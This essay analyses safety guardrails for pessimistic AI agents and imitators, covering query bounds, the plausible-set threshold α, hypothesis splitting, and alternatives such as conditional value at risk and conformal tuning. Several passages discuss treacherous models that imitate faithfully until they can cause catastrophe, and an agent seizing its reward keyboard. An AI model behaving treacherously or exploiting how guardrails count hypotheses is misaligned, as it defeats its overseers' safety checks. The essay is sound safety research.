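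A mentor who knows the right action solves this problem with one answer. But if an environment presents a new pair of actions every day, unrelated to the earlier ones, the agent has to ask every day. Cohen and Hutter's class of world-models includes environments where this continues for any finite length of time. Predicting when the agent will stop asking therefore requires an assumption about how much one answer reveals about other situations.

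### A mentor who flips coins

Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take falls to zero, as long as the agent's world-models can compute which actions those are. This is close to the natural expectation that a sufficiently pessimistic agent just copies its mentor.

But the agent can still choose among the mentor's actions in different proportions than the mentor does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. At every value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1. This departure from the mentor's policy is welcome because heads earns more and the mentor has already shown that both actions are safe.

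It also reveals a gap in the safety theorem. Suppose an observer is trying to work out whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a bias. With the agent in charge, this happens with probability 1. Yet if β is high enough, the theorem implies that the agent probably doesn't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor probably makes it, with an ordinary coin flip. The agent's earlier choices can therefore bring about an unprecedented event as long as the mentor takes the last step.

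### Would a trustworthy agent ever act?

If β is high enough for anyone to trust the pessimistic agent, the agent might always defer, making it no more useful than the mentor alone. Cohen raised much of this objection himself in his post on Cohen and Hutter's agent. He writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He adds that such an agent might never become much better than a human.

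Taken literally, "always" contradicts the theorem on deferral, which holds for every fixed β below 1. The objection is really about how long the agent takes to become useful. No theorem limits that time, and the required β can be extremely close to 1.

Cohen and Hutter respond by letting data from the mentor raise w before the agent takes over. But c stays the same, because the copy and the truth fit this data equally well. Suppose the data raises w to 0.90, and describing E takes 50 bits, so that c is about 2⁻⁵⁰. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β still has to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The agent then has to plan for every disaster predicted by any world-model with more weight than that.

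How much this limits the agent's usefulness depends on its job. If the mentor's ordinary behaviour covers everything the agent needs to do, the remaining alarms block only actions it doesn't need. But an agent meant to find new drugs or engineering designs has to do things the mentor has never done, and the alarms block those actions.

Cohen also argues that a much lower β might prevent the worst behaviour. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are and that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that considered only the keyboard hypothesis might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also takes the satisfaction hypothesis seriously expects the operators to be unhappy about this, so it avoids the plan. The satisfaction hypothesis is likely to have a lot of weight, and β only has to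 be high enough to include it. But this is an informal argument about one kind of failure, and it gives no probability of avoiding others.

### An imitator with a finite bound

Cohen and colleagues obtained a finite bound by giving the program an easier task, which is to imitate a demonstrator rather than pursue reward. The program has to learn about the demonstrator but not about the rest of the world.

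The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator. Suppose one model gives the demonstrator a 0.7 probability of going left and 0.3 of going right, while another gives 0.5 for each. The lowest values are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, which leaves a 20% chance of asking. If a lower α admits a third model, with 0.1 for left and 0.9 for right, the lowest values become 0.1 and 0.3, and the chance of asking rises to 60%.

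Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole lifetime. The expected value of this sum is at most

(number of actions) × (24 ÷ w + 12) ÷ α³,

where w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. Because the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate. It may still ask infinitely often, since a query probability of 1/√t would satisfy the bound.

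Making the agent more cautious by shrinking α tenfold makes the bound a thousand times larger. The plausible set's guarantee also requires α to be well below w. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so a true model with a tenth as much prior weight makes the bound ten thousand times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

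The imitator does far better than this bound in a toy example, where it learns to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation is a list of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. There are 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps, which is 32,768. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left because of wrong recommendations.

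In one run, a low α still has a visible effect after 1,000 steps. The leading model gives one recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.222, but the imitator gives it only 0.111 because that is the lowest value in the plausible set. That value comes from a model that differs from the leading one in a single feature and is about four million times less probable. The imitator applies the same rule to all 16 possible recommendations, so it would still pass about 63% of this client's requests to the demonstrator.

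The imitator beats the bound so easily because ordinary data can test every restaurant model. The bound also has to cover models that match the truth for a long time before diverging from it.

Cohen and colleagues' safety result for the imitator is similarly loose. It guarantees that events extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. But the bound on their probability shrinks only with roughly the cube of a logarithm. At the toy example's settings, the bound drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point, or is exactly zero.

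### How many questions does a low α cost?

Cohen announced the imitator in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the danger that a learning process selects a model with aims of its own. Such a model could predict the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would do serious harm. Commenters called these models treacherous, and much of the discussion was about how many questions defeating them would take.

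One commenter described a case in which a learner has to ask a huge number of questions. There are N equally likely hypotheses about the demonstrator and N decisions, any of which could be disastrous. On each decision, one hypothesis predicts a different action from all the others. That hypothesis is usually false, but on one decision it is true, and the action the others predict would be catastrophic. The learner doesn't know which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, that takes about a million questions.

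Cohen agreed that no method could do better in that case and said his own bound was worse. But he found the case unrealistic. He expected most wrong models to make their mistakes at the same times early on, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. Later, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the true model's weight.

The two disagreed about how large this ratio is likely to be. The commenter argued that if models are a trillion bits long, a treacherous model could easily be 100 bits shorter than the honest one. There could then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models at least as probable as the truth, and asking a question for each would be hopeless. Cohen guessed that the honest model is shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than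 one of its own parts, for example if it generates that part from a compressed description. They didn't settle the question, and how practical a low α is depends heavily on the answer.

Another commenter sketched a method that makes the role of the ratio explicit. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses the same one of two actions in a given situation, the true model has a prior weight of at least w, and all treacherous models together have a weight of at most m. The learner adds up the weight of the surviving models supporting each action. It takes an action if that action leads by more than m or if no surviving model supports the other. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

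At first, each question removes about half the surviving weight. Later, each removes at least one model of weight w or more, so the total is roughly log(1/m) + m/w. With m = 1% and w = one in a million, that is about 10,000 questions instead of a million. The first commenter expected the second term to become (m/w)² when the demonstrator's choices are partly random, which would raise the total to about a hundred million.

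The discussion also included an example of setting α too high. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted policies, and all except the true one would kill the demonstrator at the same moment. At α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 of the tied policies fit in the plausible set, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. At α = 10⁻¹¹, the set includes all of them, so the true policy disagrees with the others at the critical moment and the imitator asks the demonstrator instead of acting. The same reduction in α increases Cohen and colleagues' bound by a factor of 10²¹.

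In this example, every policy in the set agrees until the treacherous ones act, so the imitator doesn't need to ask anything before then. The imitator can therefore ask rarely and still be safe, provided the demonstrator is always available to answer. One commenter worried about this condition, since many cautious systems might stop to ask at once.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

More recent work replaces the plausible set with a measure of similarity. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must choose an action for each input in a series. Each choice has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole series. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and can learn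 only by asking what the mentor would do.

The main assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another input, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's rate of asking tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning the mentor survives and the agent almost certainly doesn't. In their proof, they divide the range of inputs into many small sections and choose the right action in each one independently. Each wrong action carries little risk when the sections are small, but the agent takes many of them. Suppose L is 1 and there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least nine-tenths of the sections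 never get a question, so the agent guesses there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving is about 0.001%.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in an approximation of this class and usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It queries the mentor at occasional random times to update the weights, which keeps mistakes rare. It also queries the mentor whenever the mentor hasn't recommended the proposed action for any sufficiently similar input, which limits the harm from each mistake.

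An untested disaster theory about valve 3 has no effect on this agent. It opens the valve if the mentor has done so in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks. The distance at which a situation counts as unfamiliar works much like α, since a stricter setting makes the agent ask more often. The agent is still vulnerable to disasters that local generalization assumes can't happen, such as a valve that is safe today and deadly tomorrow in almost identical conditions.

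With this algorithm, both the regret and the rate of asking tend to zero. The theorem shows that if n numbers describe each input and there are T steps, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the rate of asking as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table shows how many steps each takes to reach 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing each input | Steps until regret is 10% | Steps until the agent asks 10% of the time |
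|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² |

These are worst-case rates, and an actual agent could learn much faster. But a camera image contains millions of numbers, so the guarantee has practical value only if a few features capture everything relevant to safety.

The 2024 model leaves out reward, so an agent that survives by doing nothing useful counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues added reward in 2025, in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many possible states and no resets. They measure regret, the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent drives into a ditch on the first day, the reward it misses on every later day adds to its regret. Under local generalization and standard learning assumptions, both regret and the number of questions to the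 mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps.

Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks this kind of finite guarantee, but the average regret per step can fall as slowly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). At that rate, with ten numbers per state (n = 10), the average would take about 10²² steps to fall to 10%.

The 2025 guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it doesn't show that the agent will ever do better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues credit Kosoy (2019) with a stronger result on this point. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. To get this result, Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

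## Does the threshold depend on how hypotheses are counted, and what could replace it?

Each theory is tested separately for inclusion in the plausible set. A designer can therefore change a guardrail's decisions by splitting one alarming theory into several, even if nobody's beliefs about harm change.

### One alarm or ten

Suppose the true theory has a posterior weight of 95% and gives an action a 1% chance of harm. An alarming theory has the other 5% and gives the action a 90% chance of harm, because it predicts that the action will probably burst a pipe within ten hours. With α = 0.02, the alarming theory needs a weight of at least 2% to enter the plausible set. It has 5%, so the bound is 90%.

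Suppose the designer replaces the alarm with ten theories that each name a different hour for the burst. Each has a weight of 0.5% and still puts the chance of harm at 90%. The highest-ranked version would need a weight of 0.02 × 0.955, or about 1.9%, to stay in, so all ten drop out and the bound falls to 1%. Splitting the alarm into three equal versions would have the same effect.

The versions can even be identical. Bengio and colleagues require distinct theories for their result about i.i.d. data, but not for the plausible set. A collection can therefore list the same theory ten times and divide its weight among the copies. The copies always make the same predictions, so data never changes their relative weights.

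Splitting the true theory can make the guardrail more cautious. At α = 0.1, the original alarm falls below the threshold and the bound is 1%. If the designer splits the true theory into twenty versions weighted 4.75% each, the alarm ranks first, so it is in the set at every α and is the only member at α = 1.

The guarantee also depends on how hypotheses are counted. Suppose the weights above are prior weights and the alarm is true. If the alarm is a single theory with a prior weight of 5%, it stays in the set at α = 0.02 with probability at least about 60%. If it is instead split into ten versions with prior weights of 0.5% each, one of which is true, the same α gives no guarantee for the true version, and restoring the 60% would require an α ten times smaller. A designer who describes the world in finer detail therefore has to lower α to keep the guarantee, which also admits less probable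 alarms.

### Ten billion tied theories

When N theories have equal weights, the nth theory passes the test if 1/N is at least α × n/N, so n can be at most 1/α. With α = 0.0001, the plausible set holds 10,000 theories whether the collection contains 20,000 or 10 billion.

No plausible set can hold more than 1/α theories, whatever their weights. The last theory admitted has the lowest weight in the set, so the running total is at least that weight times the number of members. The theory passes only if the running total is at most its weight divided by α. The threshold therefore limits how many theories the guardrail uses, but those theories may hold little of the posterior weight. If α is 1/10,000 and ten billion theories are tied, the 10,000 that pass hold a millionth of the total weight.

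The guardrail's tie-breaking rule determines which 10,000 theories pass. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fixed list. If 10,000 of the ten billion theories are alarming, they could fill the whole set or be absent from it, depending on their places in the list. With random tie-breaking, the chance that at least one alarming theory passes is about 1%.

In the forum example of ten billion tied models, all but the true one would kill the imitator's demonstrator. The commenter who gave the example concluded that if α is too high to include every model, the designer needs a prior that ranks the true model above the treacherous ones. The commenter doubted that favouring short programs would achieve this.

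The commenter also considered what happens after the demonstrator dies. The imitator's requests for help return no action, so it gradually discards every model that predicted anything else. The remaining models fit the data perfectly, but only because they represent the death as part of what the demonstrator had always intended.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which requires α to be below δ divided by ten billion. For δ = 1%, α must be below 10⁻¹², and 0.0001 is a hundred million times that limit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that designers probably won't know the true model's prior weight and will have to estimate it.

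The β rule adds theories, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a share β of the posterior. It behaves very differently when theories are tied.

| Setting | Theories consulted | Share of posterior weight |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| β = 0.9999 | About 9.999 billion | 99.99% |
| α = 10⁻¹² | 10 billion | 100% |

If ties are broken at random, the last column also gives the chance that the set contains the true theory. The β rule is much more likely than α = 0.0001 to include it, but the rule keeps almost every theory, so at least one of them is likely to predict harm from any given action.

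The β rule is also less sensitive to splitting. In the pipe example with β = 0.98, it includes seven of the ten versions, and the bound stays at 90%. The theories it leaves out always have a combined weight below 1 − β, so if an alarming theory has at least that much weight, splitting it can't exclude every version.

Splitting a smaller alarm into several theories can still exclude it. Suppose the truth has 90% of the weight, an alarm has 4%, and six harmless rivals have 1% each. At β = 0.93, the rule includes the alarm if it is a single theory. If the designer splits it into ten equal versions of 0.4% each, the rivals rank above all of them and bring the total to 93% before any version is included.

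### Philosophers' trouble with small probabilities

Philosophers have met the same counting problem in a debate about whether to ignore very improbable outcomes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the debate with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any more life.

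Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, so that it is worth giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. It may be timid, so that it is better to forgo an arbitrarily large gain than to accept a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be non-transitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

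One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, a view called Nicolausian discounting, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But which outcomes one ignores depends on how one divides them up. Suppose the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is a single outcome, it easily passes the threshold. But if every possible way of spending those years is a separate outcome, each may be too improbable to count, and the offer seems worthless. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls ignoring improbable states "inescapably partition-sensitive".

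A defender can reply that outcomes of equal value should count as one. A guardrail could similarly merge theories that give an action the same probability of harm before applying α. This would combine the ten versions of the pipe alarm back into one. But if their estimates ranged from 89.1% to 90%, with no two the same, the designer would have to decide how close two estimates must be to merge.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, considers lotteries in which every outcome is improbable, much like the ten billion tied theories. Nobody thinks one should ignore all the outcomes of such a lottery, so Nicolausian discounting needs a procedure for choosing which to keep. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either brings back verdicts as extreme as those discounting was supposed to prevent or leads to circular preferences.

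A draw from a hundred numbered balls shows how preferences can become circular. Option X pays $2,000 for ball 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option Y always pays $20. Option Z pays $2,000 for ball 1 and $1 otherwise. Suppose someone compares the options two at a time. For each comparison, they group the balls that lead to the same pair of payments, then ignore any group with a probability below 2%.

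- X beats Y, because balls 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of 2%, which makes X worth $40 on average.
- Y beats Z, because ball 1 is now a separate state with a probability of 1%, so only the $20 and the $1 count.
- Z beats X, because balls 1 and 2 lead to different pairs of payments and are both ignored, leaving $1 against nothing.

A guardrail with a fixed plausible set and a fixed rejection threshold avoids the circle because it doesn't compare actions in this way. A system that chose separately for each pair of actions which theories to ignore might still run into it.

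Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more defensible version, called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Because it adds up probabilities along the ranking, dividing an outcome into equally good parts does not change the result.

Beckstead and Thomas still find tail discounting implausible, because it is timid. One of their objections is that timid views can make the best choice here depend on what happens in distant galaxies that nobody can affect. According to a summary of Cibinel's article, his dilemma also applies to tail discounting.

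Tail discounting can also make people plan choices they would later reverse. Someone who ignores the worst 1% of outcomes would refuse an even bet between winning $1 and losing $1 million. But suppose the bet takes place only if an event with a 2% chance occurs, and they win $1 otherwise. The overall chance of the loss is then 1%, so they ignore it and prefer keeping the bet to getting nothing if the event occurs. They know they would back out if it did occur, so they would pay in advance to make backing out impossible. A guardrail can have a similar problem if it approves the first step of a plan while ignoring a theory, then blocks the second step when new evidence makes that theory plausible enough to consider.

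Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different reason for rounding small probabilities down to zero, which is that evidence often isn't precise enough to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. This can be a good reason, and it gives some support for ignoring a posterior weight of 10⁻¹², which may reflect little more than an arbitrary choice of prior. But if the evidence is imprecise, the weight could also be too low, and that is the more dangerous mistake for a safety guarantee.

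Guardrails have an advantage over the people in these examples because the probability of harm can't exceed 100%, whereas the devil can keep increasing the prize. A theory with a weight of one in a billion therefore adds at most one in a billion to a posterior average of that probability. A guardrail needs a threshold because it uses the worst case over theories. A replacement could soften that worst case instead of deciding which theories to ignore.

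### Averaging over the worst share

Bengio and colleagues say that risk-management practice inspired their question. Some measures in that field, such as value at risk, don't depend on how the possibilities are counted. A guardrail could use a version of value at risk by ranking theories by the harm they predict from an action, discarding the 2% of posterior weight with the highest predictions, and taking the highest estimate that remains. This is tail discounting applied only to the high-harm end of the ranking.

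Conditional value at risk instead averages over the most alarming share s of the weight. In the pipe example, the alarm fills the worst 2%, so the estimate at s = 2% is 90%. At s = 10%, half the share comes from the alarm and half from the true theory, so the estimate is (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01) ÷ 0.10, or 45.5%. Splitting the alarm into ten versions with a weight of 0.5% each doesn't change the estimate, because together they fill the same 5% of the ranking.

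| Rule | One alarm at 5% | Ten versions at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible set, α = 0.02 | 90% | 1% |
| Product rule | 90% | 1% |
| Value at risk, 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Conditional value at risk, s = 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Conditional value at risk, s = 10% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Posterior average | 5.45% | 5.45% |

The product rule, which uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, is as sensitive to splitting as the plausible set. The original alarm sets the bound because its product is 0.045, compared with 0.0095 for the true theory. When the alarm is split into ten versions, each has a product of 0.0045, so the true theory sets the bound instead. Splitting can therefore reduce the product rule's overcaution, but only by keeping the alarm from setting the bound while its versions together still have 5% of the weight. The rule's guarantee for i.i.d. data doesn't prevent this, because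 it applies only once there is enough data.

Both value at risk and conditional value at risk can keep the plausible set's guarantee. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If s is smaller than this bound, the true theory alone has enough weight to fill the worst share. Every theory in that share then predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, and so does their average. The condition on s is the same as the one on α.

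For exact copies, the new condition is easier to meet. Merging them doesn't change either estimate, so a designer can use their combined prior weight. If ten copies of a true alarm have a total prior weight of 5%, s must be below δ × 5%, while with the plausible set α must be below δ × 0.5%.

The effect on overcaution is mixed. In the earlier example of ten actions and ten alarms, the true theory has a weight of 90% and each alarm has 1%. If these are also the prior weights and δ is 5%, both α and s must be below 0.045. At α = 0.044, the plausible set contains only the true theory, so a guardrail with C = 5% allows all ten actions. At s = 0.044, conditional value at risk puts each action's risk at about 23% and blocks them all. Value at risk discards the alarms and allows all ten.

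Raising s gradually reduces this overcaution. At s = 25%, the estimate is 4.1% and all ten actions pass. The guarantee also weakens gradually, because the true risk can exceed the estimate by a factor of up to s ÷ (δ × the true theory's prior weight). That factor is about 5.6 here, so the 4.1% estimate guarantees only that the true risk is below about 23%.

Value at risk has a more abrupt cutoff. If the pipe alarm had a weight of 1.9%, a guardrail that discarded the worst 2% would exclude it and estimate the risk at 1%. Conditional value at risk at s = 2% would still give an estimate of about 86%.

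Averaging over the worst share is also easier to approximate. A program that draws 10,000 theories from the posterior and averages the 200 highest harm estimates approximates the result for s = 2%, without knowing any theory's exact weight. But if the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, s must be below 10⁻⁸, and the program would need billions of draws. At that setting, an alarm with a weight of only one in a hundred million can control the estimate.

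### Judging theories by their predictions

A guardrail could instead filter theories only by how well they predicted the data, ignoring their prior weights. It would keep each theory that assigned the data at least a fraction λ of the highest probability assigned by any theory. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used such a likelihood-ratio cut-off in a 2007 model of learning under ambiguity.

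If the true theory and the pipe alarm started with equal prior weights, the data were about 5% as probable under the alarm as under the true theory. The alarm passes at λ = 0.02. The data would be just as probable under each of ten exact copies of the alarm, so the copies would all pass too.

The guarantee depends on how many wrong theories there are. The chance that a given wrong theory ever predicts the data better than the truth by a factor of 1/λ is at most λ, but these chances add up. With a million wrong theories, λ must be below about δ ÷ 1,000,000 to guarantee that the true theory stays in. Near-identical theories count separately in this calculation, so the choice of λ still depends on how theories are counted.

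If the number of theories is unlimited, there may be no guarantee. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin six times, and the collection includes a theory predicting each of the 64 possible sequences with certainty. One of them will have given the actual result a probability of 1, while the true theory gave it 1/64, or about 0.016. At λ = 0.02, the guardrail would discard the true theory.

Comparing each theory with the prior-weighted average prediction solves this problem. If the fair-coin theory has half the prior weight and the 64 sequences share the other half equally, the average probability of the observed result is 1/64. The fair-coin theory gives the result the same probability, so it passes easily.

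In general, this rule keeps every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its own prior weight. The result from Bengio and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is kept at all times, however small its prior weight and however many rivals it has. Exact copies of a theory still have no effect, and the designer doesn't need to estimate the true theory's prior weight.

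The drawback is extreme overcaution. Before any data arrives, every theory's posterior weight equals its prior weight, so every theory passes, even one with a weight of one in a trillion that predicts certain harm. A theory that copies the truth but adds a disaster in some untested situation also passes for as long as the truth does. A low prior weight no longer excludes a far-fetched prediction of harm, so with a rich collection of theories the guardrail would block almost every untried action.

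## How could the threshold be set?

A designer who keeps the plausible set has to choose α, and one who switches to value at risk has to choose a share of the posterior. The designer could base either number on the safety guarantee, the stakes of each decision or past cases. The designer could also make the system pessimistic about only some questions.

### Working backwards from the guarantee

The most direct method is to choose a failure probability δ and set α just below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, as the guarantee requires. Designers can look up the prior weight of any theory, but they don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess its weight. Suppose a designer assumes the weight is at least one in a thousand and wants δ = 1%, which puts α at about one in 100,000. If the true theory's weight is really one in 10,000, the guarantee falls from 99% to 90%, and if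 it is one in 100,000, there is no guarantee.

A designer who trusts the prior can average over it instead of making this guess. The result from Bengio and colleagues implies that a true theory with prior weight w drops out of the plausible set at some point with probability at most α ÷ w. Under the prior, this theory is true with probability w, so it adds at most α, or w if that is smaller, to the overall chance that the true theory drops out. Summing these limits over all theories gives an upper bound on that overall chance.

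In the example of ten actions and ten alarms, suppose the 90% weight and the 1% weight on each alarm are also the prior weights. At α = 0.001, the sum is 11 × 0.001, or 1.1%, but the guardrail blocks every action. At α = 0.02, it allows every action and the sum is 12%. Most of that 12% is the combined weight of the alarms, which the threshold excludes from the start. Averaging lets the designer compare the drawbacks of each setting without guessing which theory is true, but the figures are only as reliable as the prior.

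The pessimism level β is harder to derive in this way. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, 1 − β has to be below δ × c × w, where c depends on the length of the disaster's description. The designer therefore has to know something about the disaster, even though the agent is supposed to avoid it without anyone describing it.

Even when the prior weight is known, the guaranteed α can be impractical. In the exploding slot machine, it blocked nearly everything. The method also doesn't determine δ, the allowed chance of losing the guarantee. A 1% chance might be acceptable for a warehouse robot but reckless for a chemical plant.

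### Demanding more confidence for graver decisions

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that the stakes of a decision should determine how much confidence it requires. In his model, a person's beliefs form nested sets of probabilities. The person is more confident in the larger sets, but they give less precise answers. The person uses a larger set when more is at stake, then picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility over that set.

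The plausible sets for different values of α are nested in the same way, so a guardrail could use a lower α for more serious decisions. Suppose a program at a chemical plant can order spare parts or vent a tank. Under Theories 1 and 2, the control network works normally, while under Theory 3 it garbles many commands.

| | Posterior weight | Weight ÷ running total | Risk that either command goes wrong |
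|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Theory 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Theory 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 40% |

A garbled parts order costs $1,000, while a garbled command to the tank could release toxic gas. The designer sets α at 0.05 for orders and 0.01 for the tank, with C = 5% for both. For the order, the set contains Theories 1 and 2, so the bound is 2% and the program may go ahead. For the tank, the set also contains Theory 3, so the bound is 40% and the guardrail blocks the command. The evidence and the estimated risks are the same for both decisions, but Theory 3, which has 2% of the weight, is worth considering only for the tank.

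The designer would probably want to lower C for the tank as well, because if venting it carried a 3% risk under all three theories, the guardrail would allow the command at any α.

The philosophers Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg have applied Hill's approach to ensembles of scientific models, using hurricane insurance as their example. An insurer might use a narrow range of model estimates to price a small contract and a much wider range to price one that could bankrupt it.

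To use this method, a designer has to rank decisions by their stakes and decide how much confidence each level requires. Hill's model gives a reason to use more than one value of α, but it doesn't supply the values, because the confidence required at each level reflects the decision maker's own attitude to acting on uncertain beliefs.

Alarming theories can also distort the ranking that is meant to control them. If a guardrail measured the stakes by the worst outcome that any theory predicts, a theory that ordering spare parts will destroy the city would make the order a high-stakes decision. The guardrail would then lower α, which could admit that same theory and block the order. The designer can avoid this by classifying actions in advance, but then an action with an unforeseen danger may be misclassified. An agent could also reach a grave result through many low-stakes steps.

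### Tuning the threshold on held-out cases

Engineers often set a threshold by testing it on cases they didn't use to build the system. In 2022, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced conformal risk control, a version of this method that comes with a guarantee.

Suppose the designer has n actions that are known to be harmful and wants the guardrail to allow no more than a target share of such actions. The designer runs the guardrail on all of them at different values of α and counts the number k that it allows. The rule is to choose the highest α at which

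(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the target.

The added 1s account for the next case, which could be an error. With 999 harmful actions and a target of 1%, the guardrail may allow at most nine of them. If the designer tests only two settings, and the guardrail allows six at α = 0.01 and 14 at α = 0.02, the rule selects 0.01.

On average over possible samples, the chance that the guardrail allows the next harmful action is then at most the target. The proof requires that lowering α never makes errors more frequent. This holds because lowering α never lowers the bound. The proof also requires the next case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, roughly as if they were all drawn at random from the same pool. The designer doesn't need to give the true theory a prior weight or even include it among the candidates.

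The method fails for rare harms, such as chemical disasters, because there are too few examples to test on. Even if the guardrail makes no errors on n harmful cases, (0 + 1) ÷ (n + 1) must be at or below the target, so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 harmful cases.

Using a sample of ordinary actions instead doesn't help. If one action in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample of 999 has a 99% chance of containing no disasters. The guardrail then makes no errors on the sample at any setting, and with a target of 0.1% the rule selects α = 1, the most permissive. The guarantee still holds because far fewer than 0.1% of actions are disastrous to begin with, but the guardrail doesn't stop any of the disastrous ones.

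Novel harms are even harder to account for, because no sample contains them. A theory that matches the truth except for predicting a disaster in some untried situation makes the same predictions as the truth about every held-out case. Tuning will favour an α that excludes such theories, because including them blocks useful actions without preventing any recorded harm. A capable agent can also move into situations that the sample doesn't represent, which breaks the exchangeability condition.

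Held-out cases are more useful for measuring overcaution, because safe actions are plentiful. With 999 known-safe actions and a target of 5%, the designer could lower α until the guardrail blocked 49 of them. This gives α a lower limit, while the safety guarantee gives it an upper limit. If the lower limit is 0.001 and the upper limit is 0.00001, no α satisfies both. The designer then has to accept a weaker guarantee or more blocked actions, or collect more evidence.

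### Being pessimistic about selected questions

In his post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen describes another approach, a form of pessimism suited to machine learning. A component called the Adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent low rewards but must still fit the data almost as well as the best model available. The agent trains inside this world-model, so it learns to avoid whatever the Adversary can model as harmful while still fitting the data.

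The Adversary's model may fit worse by a set allowance, which works much like α. If the measure of fit is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of all the data, plus a matching penalty for complexity, an allowance of 4.6 admits models with at least 1% of the best model's posterior weight.

Cohen's main suggestion for reducing overcaution is for an agent to be pessimistic about certain questions and risk-neutral about the rest. Given a dataset of truths and lies, for example, an agent could be pessimistic about "Am I telling a lie right now?" but risk-neutral about "whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays".

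Suppose that taking a ferry on a Tuesday would gain an agent 0.05 in reward, but a theory with a weight of 0.1% predicts that the agent would lose all its future reward, worth 1. An agent that is pessimistic about everything stays ashore if α is low enough to include this theory. An agent that is risk-neutral about ferries boards, because it expects to lose 0.001 and gain 0.05. It can still be pessimistic about lying and refuse to make a statement if a theory with the same weight predicts that the statement is a lie.

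A guardrail already partly works this way, because it takes the worst case only over the probability of H. If H means "the agent tells a lie", a theory about an angry god doesn't raise the bound unless it also predicts lying, but if H means "something terrible happens", the same theory can stop the agent from boarding the ferry. Designers can reduce overcaution by defining harm more narrowly, without changing α.

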